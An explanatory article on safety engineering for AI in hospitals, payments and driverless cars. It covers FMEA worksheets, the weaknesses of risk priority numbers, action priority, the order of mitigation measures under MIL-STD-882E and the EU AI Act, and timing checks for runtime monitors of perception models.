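# Preventing or Detecting Failures in Safety-Critical AI

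## What it means to prevent, limit or catch an AI failure

Safety-critical AI is AI whose mistakes can injure people or cause them serious loss. Hospitals use it to read scans, banks and companies use it to move money, and it drives some cars. No such system is free of error, so the people responsible for one have to decide whether to focus on making its failures rarer, making them less harmful, or catching them before they cause harm.

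An AI failure is an output or action that departs from what the AI's task requires, even if no one has been harmed yet. For example, a model that reads chest scans might miss a small tumour, an AI agent that pays a company's invoices might send €40,000 to the wrong account, or a driverless car might treat the road ahead as clear while a pedestrian is crossing it.

Prevention is any measure that lowers the number of such failures. For example, developers could train the scan reader on more small tumours. The company could supply account numbers from its signed contracts, so the agent no longer has to read them off emailed invoices. The carmaker could add a sensor that works in the dark.

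Severity reduction limits the harm of a failure whether or not anyone notices it. A cap on each payment does this, and so does a lower speed, because a slower car hits a pedestrian less hard even if none of its systems detects them. Harm is harder to limit when a scan misses a tumour, but a shorter interval before the next routine scan would give the tumour less time to grow.

Detection means noticing that the AI has failed. A second radiologist may read the scan before the report goes out, or a clerk may compare the payment with the purchase order while the bank still holds the money. In the car, a separate radar unit may register an obstacle on a path that the driving software treats as clear. Detection in this sense does not include finding the tumour or the pedestrian, which is the AI's own task. Detecting a failure prevents harm only if a person or mechanism acts on it in time.

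### The FMEA worksheet

Engineers have a standard worksheet method for sorting such measures, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways a system can fail and rates each one. According to ECRI's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2019), a US military manual outlined the procedure in 1949, NASA used it for the Apollo missions, and Ford brought it to the car industry amid the controversy over the safety of its Pinto. *75 Years of FMEAs* (Barsalou, 2024) points out that Ford and Toyota were both using the method before 1977, the year some authors say Ford created it.

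Medicine adopted failure mode and effect analysis later. *Using Health Care Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* (DeRosier, Stalhandske and colleagues, 2002) describes how the US Department of Veterans Affairs adapted the method for its hospitals, partly because staff who applied the industrial severity scale to patient care kept giving the top score of 10. The body that accredits American hospitals also required them to assess at least one high-risk process in advance each year, according to the VA National Center for Patient Safety's *Healthcare Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (HFMEA)*.

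Each row of the worksheet describes one failure, from cause to consequence. Accendo Reliability's *Leveraging the Value of Today*, a tutorial on the method, gives an example row for a power steering pump. The failure mode, or way the part fails, is too little pressure at the outlet. The cause is that someone specified a hydraulic fluid that is too thin. The low pressure increases friction at the steering gear, which makes the steering heavy and could lead to an accident. Two more columns list the existing controls. Design guidelines for choosing the fluid are a prevention control, and a durability test of the vehicle is a detection control. These columns should include only measures already in place or planned, since a team that enters what it hopes to do will underestimate the risk.

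The team then gives three ratings, each from 1 to 10:

- **Severity** is how bad the harm is if the failure takes effect. The Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980), a later revision of the military procedure, ties severity to the worst potential consequence, not the usual one.
- **Occurrence** is how often the failure happens.
- **Detection** is how likely someone is to notice the failure, and its scale runs backwards. In *Failure mode and effects analysis-guided digital redesign*, a hospital study of how tissue samples travel from surgery to the laboratory, a higher score means poorer detectability, so a 10 marks a failure that will probably slip through.

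Teams decide which row to work on first by multiplying the ratings into a risk priority number (RPN) or, in newer automotive practice, by looking up a high, medium or low action priority.

Severity and occurrence are easy to confuse. A reader of the Accendo tutorial asked whether a retaining ring that delays a shaft from pulling out of its hole lowers the severity of that failure. Carl Carlson, who answers questions there, replied that the severity stays high if a pull-out has severe consequences, and that the ring may have lowered the occurrence instead. By contrast, a speed limit on a driverless car lowers severity because each collision does less damage, even though the software fails to detect pedestrians as often as before.

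*Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications* (Mercolli, Rominger and Shi, 2024) applies such a worksheet to an AI model that marks tumours on PET/CT scans for a physician, who interprets the output and decides on treatment. The paper rates three causes of a wrong output.

| Cause of the wrong output | Occurrence | Severity | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
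| Hardware failure | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Input outside the model's valid range | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Model that is not robust | 3 | 8 | 10 |

The last row stands out because a tumour that the model leaves unmarked can lead to the wrong treatment without anyone noticing. These numbers are expert judgements that exclude any checks the clinic already has. Mercolli and colleagues follow a radiotherapy procedure that leaves existing safeguards out of the first round to avoid bias, and lowers the detection rating only in a later round if, say, a second physician must sign off the decision. Accendo Reliability instead counts existing controls from the start. Two worksheets can therefore rate the same system very differently, so anyone comparing them needs to know which convention each team used.

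The ratings also depend on one another. *A method for empirically validating FMEA RPN scores*, a study from a radiotherapy clinic, repeats a warning from the same procedure that a failure's severity may depend on whether staff detect it. A missed tumour creates some extra work if a second reader catches it the same afternoon, but the patient may die if nobody does.

### Detection before release, in use and after harm

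In product design, detection mostly means finding a fault early. Accendo Reliability defines a design's detection control as one that exposes the problem before the design goes into production. The equivalent for AI is testing before release, on scans with known diagnoses, past payments or simulated streets. A flaw that testers find at this stage harms nobody if someone fixes it or holds back the release. Users then encounter the failure less often, so for them a successful test works as prevention.

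Detection in use comes after the failure but before the harm. The tissue-sample study rates the chance that staff identify a failure before it reaches the next step or hurts the patient. Whether they have any chance depends on the time to harm, which may be a second or two for the pedestrian and months for the tumour. A good detection rating at one stage, testing or use, does not imply a good rating at the other. A durability test may reliably expose a fluid that is too thin, but a driver may still have no warning of it on the road. Similarly, a scan reader can pass every test its developers set while the hospital has no way to notice a scan it gets wrong.

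Detecting a failure after it has caused harm can protect only later cases. DeRosier and colleagues observed that most hospital reporting systems worked this way, so people learned of a problem only after a patient had been injured. They thought it more progressive to also study close calls, where something went wrong but no serious harm followed, and they designed their own method to find weak points before even a close call occurs. Late detection can still be very useful with AI, because the same model often runs in many hospitals or cars, and one well-investigated accident can lead to a repair in all of them. For the same reason, a flaw may have hurt people in many places before anyone traces it.

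### AI as the system at risk and AI as the safeguard

AI can also be the safeguard that catches the failures of people or other machines. For example, a model may reread scans after a radiologist has cleared them, and an automatic brake may act when a driver looks away.

European law covers both roles with one term, "safety component". *Article 3* of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines this as a part that fulfils a safety function, meaning it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property, or a part whose failure endangers them. The regulation that amended this definition, available on EUR-Lex, leaves it to the provider of the AI system to determine the intended purpose. A part whose failure would endanger people or property qualifies whatever its intended purpose.

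Many AI systems are both a safeguard and a possible source of failure. A bank installs a fraud screen to stop transfers that a criminal has set up or talked a customer into making. When the screen misses one, the miss is an AI failure with its own severity, occurrence and detection ratings, so it needs its own row in the worksheet. A genuine payment that the screen blocks is also a failure and needs a separate row. Similarly, an AI cancer reader used as a second check has failed if it misses a tumour, even though a radiologist missed it first.

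Analysts normally treat each failure as the only one in the system. Under the Department of Defense's standard, when they analyze a backup, they must also assume the failure that made it necessary, and when nobody can notice a failure, they must work out what a second failure on top of it would do. Applying the backup rule to a fraud screen means assuming that a fraud is already under way and asking what happens if the screen misses it. Analysts who list the screen only as a control against some other failure will not consider this.

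### Why learned models make both routes hard

Prevention works best when engineers can list the causes of a failure. They can nearly do this for a steering pump, but not for a learned model, which developers train on examples instead of programming rule by rule. The model's behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can tell from them which inputs the model will get wrong. In their worksheet, Mercolli and colleagues list the cause of the most worrying failure as a "non-robust model", which does little more than restate that the model sometimes fails.

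The 1980 military standard for FMEA excluded software. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that FMEA suits software poorly because it belongs to a family of techniques for hardware parts that fail at random, at rates engineers have measured. Software failures are systematic, meaning they have a definite cause in the design and only a design change removes them. Khlaaf concludes that FMEA is unsuitable for AI, and that even for hardware it should be part of a wider analysis of the whole system.

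This objection seems too strong for the clinical example. Mercolli and colleagues treat the AI as one unreliable step in a larger process and look for checks around it, which they can do without knowing why it fails. The objection is more convincing when applied to the occurrence rating. A developer can measure how often a model errs on test cases, but that rate will hold in use only as long as the new cases resemble the test cases.

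Methods designed for learned systems only partly close the gap. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts hazard analysis to controllers that learn by trial and error. It breaks the controller's mission into subtasks and disturbs the conditions in simulation to see where the controller fails. The method cannot guarantee finding every scenario that ends in a loss, and may miss rare ones. It also identifies correlations between conditions and failures but gives only limited insight into the causes.

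The obstacle to detection is different, because a wrong output often looks like a right one. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) reviews models that interpret medical images in words. Their errors include reporting fluid around the lungs on normal chest X-rays, placing findings on the wrong side of the body and omitting significant findings, all in clinically coherent text. Omissions are probably the hardest to notice, because the report contains no statement to check. Likewise, a wrong account number can be as well formed as the right one, and when the car's software fails to register a pedestrian, it treats the road as empty.

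A model's confidence score is a weak guide to whether its output is correct. In *Uncovering Overconfident Failures in CXR Models via Augmentation-Sensitivity Risk Scoring* (2025), researchers made small, clinically plausible changes to chest X-rays and measured how much the models' internal representations shifted. The models missed more findings on the images with the largest shifts, despite high confidence and good overall scores.

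Ma, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Medical AI Encodes a "Feeling of Error"*, also looked inside a model, one that outlines tumours. They counted an outline as a failure when its measured quality, such as its overlap with the correct outline, did not exceed a set threshold. The model had fewer and weaker active internal features when it failed than when it succeeded. A classifier trained on those features caught failures better than methods based on the model's output. When the output-based methods raised the score for catching failures by 20 points, outline quality fell by 8 to 10 points, because the corrections also spoiled acceptable outlines. The classifier's results are encouraging, but the team trained it on failures they could label using known answers, and a new kind of failure may not resemble them.

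Plausible errors can also make reviewers less vigilant. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that repeated satisfactory use increases people's reliance on a system faster than its reliability warrants, and that severe failures may be too rare to correct this. Their paper is a perspective piece and does not estimate how common the problem is. If they are right, a clerk who has approved several hundred correct payments in a row may check the next one less carefully and miss an error.

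## Rating failures and choosing which measure comes first

A worksheet can run to hundreds of rows, and few teams can work on all of them. The traditional way to choose is by risk priority number:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detection

The result lies between 1 and 1,000. The team starts with the highest number and works down until it runs out of time or money.

### Why the risk priority number misleads

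Two very different failures can have the same RPN. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, gives two manufacturing examples that both score 240. The first has a severity of 10, an occurrence of 8 and a detection rating of 3. The factory catches almost all of these faulty products before they ship, but one that slips through can kill a customer. The second has a severity of 3, an occurrence of 8 and a detection rating of 10. The factory catches few of these, but they cause only minor annoyance. Older car-industry practice required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN, but teams still relied on the RPN for less severe failures.

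The ratings are ranks, so multiplying them has no clear meaning. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. Wheeler (2011) explains in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers* that multiplication needs a scale with equal steps and a true zero, and severity ratings have neither. Celsius temperatures have equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so 20° is not twice as hot as 10°.

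Suppose a team grades severity and occurrence as low, medium or high, labels the grades 1, 2 and 3, and multiplies the two labels to score each failure. A failure that is medium on both scores 4, and one with low severity and high occurrence scores 3. If the team labels the top grade 5 instead, the grades keep their order, but the second failure now scores 5 and ranks above the first.

Multiplying the ratings also gives very different failures the same score. The three scales allow 1,000 combinations, but Wheeler points out that these yield only 120 different RPNs, unevenly spaced. Up to 24 combinations share a single score, while no failure can score between 900 and 1,000. An RPN of 360 is higher than the scores of 862 of the 1,000 combinations, though it sounds moderate. Fifteen combinations score exactly 360. One is a safety hazard that occurs without warning in about one vehicle in three,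 which engineers have a fairly good chance of catching during design. Another is an equally common flaw in fit and finish that they cannot catch.

Bowles (2005), in *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization in a Failure Modes Effects and Criticality Analysis*, adds that the RPN's sensitivity to small changes varies. Raising the detection rating by one point adds 80 to the RPN of the deadly factory failure, because its other two ratings multiply to 80, but adds only 24 for the annoying one. Teams often disagree by a point, so the same disagreement can matter far more in one row than in another.

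The RPN also weighs prevention against detection arbitrarily. Improving the deadly failure's detection rating from 3 to 1 lowers its RPN from 240 to 80, while halving its occurrence rating from 8 to 4 lowers the RPN only to 120. The team would choose better inspection, although the ratings don't show how many lives either measure would save. Multiplying factors like this makes sense only when they are real quantities. OpenRegulatory (2025), a consultancy for medical device makers, warns them never to multiply probability numbers that do not lie between 0 and 1.

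Wheeler's alternative keeps the ratings but does no arithmetic on them. The team rates severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 5 and writes the ratings in that order as a three-digit code. Sorting the codes from high to low puts the most severe failures at the top and uses the other two ratings only to break ties. One reader of his column objected that, on ten-point scales, this ranks a failure coded 811 above one coded 799, even though the first is only slightly more severe, very rare and easy to catch, while the second happens constantly and almost always escapes detection. This is a good objection, because the method ignores occurrence and detection whenever severity differs.

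### Action priority

The car industry chose a compromise in 2019, when its American and German associations published a joint handbook. According to *AIAG & VDA FMEA Handbook*, a brochure from the German co-publisher, VDA QMC, the handbook replaces the RPN with action priority. Teams look up the priority in a table that gives severity the most weight, then occurrence, then detection.

Barsalou (2022), in *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority*, compares two failures with an RPN of 120. Ratings of 10 for severity, 6 for occurrence and 2 for detection give a high priority, while ratings of 2, 6 and 10 give a low one. For a high priority, the team must either make an improvement or write down a strong justification for not making one. For a medium priority it should do one or the other, and for a low priority it may do neither. The priorities rank the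 need for action, not the level of risk.

Barsalou also simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings to see whether action priority saves work. Compared with a rule that demands action at an RPN of 100 or more, acting on high and medium priorities required about as many actions, and acting on high priorities alone required fewer. The simulation cannot show whether teams using action priority pick the right failures, because the combinations did not come from real products with known outcomes.

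The handbook also changed how teams set the ratings. The older manuals based occurrence on an estimated failure rate, which teams often had to guess. According to Quality Digest, teams now rate occurrence and detection by the kind of control in place, and technical controls score better than those that depend on workers' attention. In the tables for manufacturing processes, human inspection cannot earn a detection rating better than 6, and even the best rules of conduct cannot bring the occurrence rating below 2. These tables cover checks made before a product reaches the customer, and the handbook covers monitoring in use in a separate supplement.

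An occurrence rating of 1 means that the cause cannot physically produce the failure, so the priority is low even if severity and detection are both rated 10. A part that fits only one way round can get this rating. A learned model probably cannot get it for its errors in general, but designers can sometimes rule out a particular error by restricting what the model can do. For example, an invoice agent that can only choose from a stored list of verified accounts cannot pay an account outside the list, although it can still choose the wrong supplier.

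### A check that stops the cause

Quality Digest tests the new weighting on a case from the Japanese engineer Shigeo Shingo. A drill press made four reference holes in a metal flange. The worker first had to set the flange against three reference surfaces in a jig, a frame that holds the part. If the flange did not touch all three, the holes ended up in the wrong places. The factory relied on the worker's vigilance to prevent this.

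The magazine, not Shingo, assigned the ratings. Severity is 7 because misplaced holes mean the flange must be scrapped and may stop a customer's assembly line. Occurrence is 8 because vigilance is only somewhat effective, and detection is also 8 because a person might not notice the bad holes. The action priority is high.

The factory then ran electric wires to the three reference surfaces so that the drill would not start unless current flowed through all three. This interlock cost about $25 in 1980s money, and Shingo reported that mounting errors disappeared. The detection rating fell from 8 to 2, which would cut the RPN from 448 to 112, but the action priority stayed high.

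Something seems wrong with a ranking that does not change when the harm disappears. One explanation is that the interlock is in the wrong column. The correct column depends on which event the team calls the failure. The magazine's worksheet lists the badly seated flange as the failure. Workers still seat flanges badly, so occurrence stays at 8 and the interlock counts as detection. If the team had listed the misplaced hole instead, the interlock would have cut occurrence to almost nothing and would count as prevention.

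The same ambiguity arises with AI, where the answer depends on where the system ends. Suppose software compares each account number with the supplier's contract. The check is prevention if it runs inside the payment system and rejects a wrong number before any order goes out, because the system then produces fewer wrong payments. It is detection if the bank runs it on orders it has received. The team can defend either entry as long as it counts the check only once, since lowering both ratings for one check would make the row look safer than it is.

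It makes sense to leave the interlock under detection because the worker still has to stop and reposition flanges. According to the magazine, this irritation wears down performance when it is frequent. It may also tempt someone to bypass the wires, and the bad holes would then return at the old rate. The magazine suggests adding plungers that push the flange against the surfaces. That would lower occurrence to 2 or 3 and the action priority to low.

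The unchanged priority is therefore a poor measure of the remaining harm, but a useful reminder that safety depends on one device. Under the handbook's rules, a team may keep a high-priority row as it is if it documents a strong justification, and a record of no misplaced holes since the interlock was installed would seem to be one. Teams working with AI will probably need this option often, because a model with a high error rate can keep a high priority even when its output goes through a very good automatic check.

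### The order of measures

Ratings help a team decide which failure to work on, but not what to do about it. For that, safety standards rank the possible measures. The US Department of Defense's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012), ranks five kinds from most to least effective. AcqNotes' *Element 4 Identify and document risk mitigation measures* lists them in full. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the official text of the EU AI Act's rule on risk management, gives a shorter order of three steps. The table applies both orders to the agent that pays invoices.

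| MIL-STD-882E | Article 9 | Invoice-paying agent |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a design without the hazard | Eliminate or reduce the risk through design | Let the agent pay only verified accounts |
| Change the design to lower severity or probability | Eliminate or reduce the risk through design | Cap the sum of each payment |
| Add engineered devices that interrupt the accident | Add mitigation and control measures | Block a payment that does not match a purchase order |
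| Add devices that warn people | Add mitigation and control measures | Alert a clerk to an unusual payment |
| Use signs, procedures, training and protective equipment | Inform and, where appropriate, train the deployer | Train the clerk to compare documents |

Article 9 does not mention warning devices, which fit best under control measures. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, has a similar three-step order: inherently safe design and manufacture, then protective measures, then safety information and, where appropriate, training.

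Under this order, detection that triggers an automatic block comes third, because it interrupts the accident without anyone's help, and detection that triggers an alert comes fourth, because someone has to respond. This makes the argument over the drilling jig less important, because the plungers are a design change, the interlock is an engineered device, and the worker's vigilance comes last, whichever column of the worksheet each is in.

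MIL-STD-882E also has no detection rating. Its risk matrix combines an accident's severity with its probability, so a check lowers the risk rating only if it makes harm less likely or less serious. An accident that could kill someone ranks as a medium risk even when its probability is below about one in a million. The risk is removed from the ranking only when the hazard is gone, and the standard does not count warnings, training or protective equipment as removing the hazard. For the two highest severity categories, designers should also avoid relying on signs, procedures, training and protective equipment alone. AcqNotes' *MIL-STD 882E System Safety* notes that the assessment must include hazards from autonomy and AI.

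The order is a default and can be wrong in a particular case. Retraining a model is a design measure, but if it removes only a few of the errors, a reliable automatic block further down the list may prevent more harm. MIL-STD-882E allows for this by taking account of cost, schedule and performance, and Article 9 requires elimination or reduction by design only as far as technically feasible. Still, a team that goes straight to warnings and training should be able to explain why no measure higher on the list would work.

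*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules on high-risk AI, including Article 9, which will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the EU laws listed in Annex I. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

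Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Article 9 will not apply directly to products in Section B of Annex I, which include road vehicles. For products in Section A, which include medical devices, the European Commission may limit the Article 9 requirement where existing product law protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

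### Rating a medical imaging model

The worksheet for the model that marks tumours on PET/CT scans applies these methods to a learned system. In an earlier version of their paper, *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications*, Mercolli, Rominger and Shi (2022) multiply the ratings into risk priority numbers (RPNs). A hardware failure scores 5, input outside the model's valid range scores 30, and a model that is not robust scores 240.

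Much of the gap comes from the detection ratings. Improper input is rated 3 because the resulting output should look more or less obviously faulty. The non-robust model is rated 10 because nobody may notice a missed tumour if no experienced specialist reviews the images before the treatment decision. The model's ratings are 8 for severity, 3 for occurrence and 10 for detection, the same three numbers as the factory's minor annoyance in a different order. Because the RPN is the product of the three ratings, the missed tumour and the minor annoyance both score 240.

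The action priority of a failure can depend on its severity rating. In the examples Barsalou gives from the car industry's table, an occurrence rating of 2 or 3 with a detection rating of 7 or worse gives a high priority if severity is 9 or 10. Mercolli and colleagues rate the severity of a missed tumour at 8, but they rate damage to the patient at 10 in a second worksheet for the physicians' part of the process. Clinical and automotive scales do not match exactly, but a clinic that borrows the table should first decide which severity rating to use.

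The top ratings on the clinical scales also cover wide ranges. A detection rating of 10 applies to every failure with more than a 20% chance of going unnoticed. A second reader who catches 70% of the model's errors would therefore leave the rating at 10, although most of the affected patients would benefit. The top occurrence rating applies to every failure that happens in more than 5% of cases. If the model marked tumours wrongly on one scan in ten, its occurrence rating would be 10 instead of 3, and the RPN would rise from 240 to 800.

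Mercolli and colleagues chose the rating of 3 because they did not expect ordinary variation in scans to strain the model much. They still treated the model as unreliable, and their experiment supports that caution. They trained a model to outline the liver on CT scans from 131 patients, and it did well on test images. They then shifted each pixel slightly in the direction that would increase the model's error. A person could hardly see the difference, but the outline became clearly worse. Training a model on such altered images can make it more robust, but this takes more computing power and can reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Because anyone is unlikely to tamper with a hospital's scans this way, the experiment shows a weakness under extreme conditions and does not give a failure rate.

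The paper adds a fault tree, a diagram that traces the harm back to its causes, to find where a check would help most. The model causes a wrong prescription only if its output is wrong and the physicians do not notice. The clinic could therefore concentrate all its checks on the physicians' decision and lower the detection rating in the next round. With a rating of 2, the RPN would fall from 240 to 48.

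The car industry's tables would not allow that rating for human inspection, which gets a 6 at best. That would leave the RPN at 144. The physicians' worksheet has a similar problem. It rates a misinterpretation caused by faulty AI output 6 for occurrence, 10 for severity and 2 for detection, giving an RPN of 120. If that 2 depends on people noticing the mistake, the automotive limit would triple the RPN to 360. Only studies of reviewers can show how well physicians catch plausible errors.

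Relying on the physicians alone would also reverse the usual order of measures. Mercolli and colleagues recognize that the physicians would then be the only barrier between a model error and the patient, and they recommend having several. Vendors should document which disturbances they tested the model against. Clinics should keep their own test set, including corrupted and deliberately altered images, and can rerun it after every software update. If a vendor's tests closely match the clinic's work, they could justify a lower occurrence rating and perhaps a lower detection rating.

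### Rating the training pipeline

A single worksheet row for "non-robust model" gives a developer little to work on. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, most of them at the autonomous vehicle company Torc Robotics, break it down by applying the worksheet to the process of building a model. They divide that process into eleven steps, from requesting data to analyzing feedback after release, and list possible failures and remedies for each.

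Many of these causes are concrete enough to prevent. If data collection takes too long, the seasons change and developers train the model on outdated conditions, so the data request should specify season, weather and time of day. Cameras and laser sensors may record the same moment at slightly different times, but accurate time stamps can correct this. Dirt on a lens can distort the data, and comparing new readings with a stored baseline can reveal the problem. A test set derived from the training data makes a model look more reliable than it is, so developers need to collect an independent one. The paper also advises against letting a model continue to learn after release, because it could change in untested ways.

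The team uses short guide words to find such causes. For data preparation, "missing" points to badly handled gaps in the data, "incorrect" to measurements on the wrong scale, and "too little" to a model that lacks useful inputs. According to Schmitt and colleagues, machine-learning experts already know most of the remedies but tend to apply them only when a model performs poorly. The worksheet gives them a reason to go through the whole list beforehand.

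Some of the remedies fit their causes badly. The template's remedy for a lack of useful inputs is to record every change to the data, which helps developers trace the problem later but does not supply the missing inputs. Its remedy for a poor choice of algorithm is to tune the settings of the algorithm already chosen. A team that copies these rows may believe it can prevent a failure when it can only investigate one.

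The team also still has to choose the ratings. Severity is hard to judge this early because missing winter data can cause harm only once a vehicle misreads a snowy road, and other safeguards may still prevent it. The template keeps the RPN column, so it has the same problems with multiplied ranks unless the team uses action priority instead. Schmitt and colleagues leave a proof of concept to future work and present the worksheet as one part of a wider safety case.

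## Checking whether a failure can be caught in time

Once a system is in use, detection prevents harm only if it leaves enough time to respond. Before relying on it, a team should therefore check that:

detection time + response time < time to harm

Detection time runs from the failure until a person or device detects it. Response time runs from then until someone or something has stopped or corrected the effects. Time to harm is the shortest time in which the failure could cause harm if nothing intervened. Suppose an agent enters a wrong account number at noon, the bank sends the money at 4 pm, and cancelling a payment takes half an hour. A clerk has to notice the error by 3.30 pm to prevent the loss.

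### The fault tolerant time interval

The test comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and is based on the fault tolerant time interval. *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals* (Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard's definition of this interval as the minimum time from a fault in such a system to a possible hazardous event. *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which adapts the idea to networks of connected devices, divides the time after a fault into a detection interval and a reaction interval, which ends when the system reaches a controlled state. Together, the detection and reaction intervals must be shorter than the fault tolerant time interval.

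Because the time to harm is a minimum, the other two times should be maximums. Texas Instruments' safety guidance for its microcontrollers (2023) defines the detection interval as the longest time a safety mechanism will take to detect a fault. If a check runs every 100 milliseconds, the average time between a fault and the next check is 50 milliseconds, but it is almost 100 for a fault that appears just after a check.

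The end of the interval is harder to determine than its start. *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development* (Denomme, Hooson and Winkelman, 2019) points out that ISO 26262 requires engineers to identify the interval and divide it up but gives them very little guidance on how. According to Jones and colleagues, engineers can record precisely when a fault occurs, but they judge subjectively when the hazardous event begins. If a car drifts out of its lane, for example, the length of the interval depends on whether the event begins when a wheel crosses the line, when another car comes close, or when a collision becomes unavoidable.

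Jones and colleagues propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from factors such as distance, relative speed, visibility and road conditions. Engineers introduce a fault, measure how long the score takes to pass a threshold, and use the shortest time they find. This makes the measurement repeatable, but someone still has to choose a threshold for each combination of malfunction and driving situation.

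With AI, it can be unclear whether the error that starts the interval counts as a malfunction. The guideline part of the standard, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards from malfunctioning behaviour and excludes a system's nominal performance. A model can miss a pedestrian while the camera, computer and software all work as designed, which is hard to classify as a malfunction. The timing test still makes sense for such an error, but a car can meet the standard without passing the test.

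A car cannot compare its perception model's output with the truth while driving. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) explain in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that a monitor has to look for indirect signs of an error instead. It can compare the output with another sensor, the laws of physics or earlier images, or look for unusual activity inside the model. Some of these signs take time to appear. For example, if a pedestrian vanishes from one image, that may be a passing glitch, so a monitor that compares images over time may need several images before it can raise a reliable alarm.

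### Rating monitoring in use

The car industry's 2019 FMEA handbook has a supplement, FMEA for monitoring and system response, that includes timing in the ratings. SAE International (2021) added it to its own FMEA standard. Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs* explains that the supplement covers failures during customer use. The team works out whether the system or the user detects the failure, and whether the response keeps the vehicle in a safe state. A design without monitoring does not need the supplement.

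The supplement keeps the severity rating. It replaces occurrence with frequency, which is how often the cause of the failure arises in relevant situations over the vehicle's life, and it replaces detection with monitoring. A draft of the scales appears in VDA QMC's *New global FMEA standard* (2018). These are some of the monitoring ratings, in shortened form:

| Monitoring rating | What happens when the failure occurs |
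|---|---|
| 10 | Nothing detects it, or nothing detects it within the fault tolerant time interval |
| 6 | The system or the driver detects it and responds in many operating conditions |
| 4 | The system or the driver detects it and responds in most operating conditions |
| 3 | The system detects it and responds automatically in time, with high probability |
| 1 | The system always detects it and responds automatically in time, in any operating condition |

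An alarm that always comes too late gets a 10, the same as no alarm. Ratings of 3 or better require an automatic response, so a safeguard that depends on the driver can get a 4 at best. This cap resembles the handbook's limit on human inspection in factories.

Good monitoring also does not make up for frequent failures. In VDA QMC's draft, a failure with a severity of 10 and a frequency of 5 or more has a high action priority even if monitoring is rated 1 or 2. The stated reason is that customers get warnings and unplanned trips to the workshop, even though the safety requirements are met. A frequency of 10 also covers causes whose frequency is unknown. Developers of a new AI model often won't know how frequent a cause is, so the most severe failures would have a high priority whatever monitoring they add.

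### A pedestrian 30 metres ahead

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 m/s, and its software treats the road as clear although a pedestrian is standing 30 m ahead. The car can brake at 7 m/s². Its braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration:

13.9² ÷ (2 × 7) = 13.8 m

That leaves 16.2 m, which the car covers in 1.17 seconds. A monitor has to detect the failure and engage the brakes within that time.

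| Total delay before braking | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 s | 9.7 m | The car stops 6.5 m short of the pedestrian |
| 1.17 s | 16.2 m | The car only just stops in time |
| 1.5 s | 20.8 m | The car hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h |
| 2.16 s or more | 30 m | The car hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h |

With a delay of 0.7 seconds before braking, the car stops short of the pedestrian. It takes 2.68 seconds to stop, including the delay, and would reach the pedestrian in 2.16 seconds without braking. Comparing these two times would wrongly suggest that the response comes too late, because braking also slows the car's approach. When a response slows the harm down like this, the team should instead work out the latest moment at which the response can begin and still succeed.

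With a delay of 1.5 seconds, detection no longer prevents the collision but makes it less severe. The car hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h, down from 50 km/h, with about a third of its original kinetic energy. The pedestrian may still be badly hurt, so a team should record the lower impact speed and rate the residual harm rather than count the failure as caught in time.

The deadline also depends on road conditions and speed. If a slippery road limits braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 24.1 m to stop and has 0.42 seconds to react. The 0.7-second delay that was short enough on a dry road now leads to an impact at about 20 km/h. At 30 km/h on the dry road, the car has 3 seconds to react. Lowering the speed, which is normally a way to make a failure less severe, therefore also allows more time to detect it.

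Designers may deliberately use some of this time to avoid false alarms. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) describes a robot safety system that detected a frozen AI processor in about 2 milliseconds but took 2 seconds to report a faulty sensor, because its designers had set that threshold to keep brief noise from triggering a report. A two-second delay may suit a robot that, like this one, has a second unit that keeps working, but it is longer than the car's 1.17 seconds. Uber's test car also had a built-in delay when it killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

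### Driving monitors and response delay

Researchers often report how many failures a monitor catches without allowing any time for the response. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) measures how much allowing for that time changes the results. The monitor, MarMot, runs the driving model on each camera image and on an altered copy, then compares the two outputs. If the copy is a mirror image, for example, the steering should turn by the same amount in the opposite direction. If it does not, the model is probably unreliable on that stretch of road. Other versions of the test make small changes, such as darkening or blurring the image, that should hardly affect the steering.

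The team tested MarMot and several rival monitors on a small rover that followed a taped track indoors. They made the rover fail by distorting its camera images, for instance with artificial fog, or by giving it badly trained driving models. The mirror-image version raised an alarm before 35% of the failures from distorted images on one test track and 65% on the other, and before all the failures from badly trained models.

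Each alarm then had to come early enough to allow for processing and a response before the rover left the track. When the required lead time was one or two seconds, every monitor became much less accurate on the distorted images. The monitors had little time to begin with, because the rover left the track only about five to seven seconds after a distortion began. With badly trained models, the rover took 20 to 40 seconds to leave the track. In these cases MarMot lost almost no accuracy even with a lead time of four seconds, while most of its rivals got steadily worse as the lead time increased.

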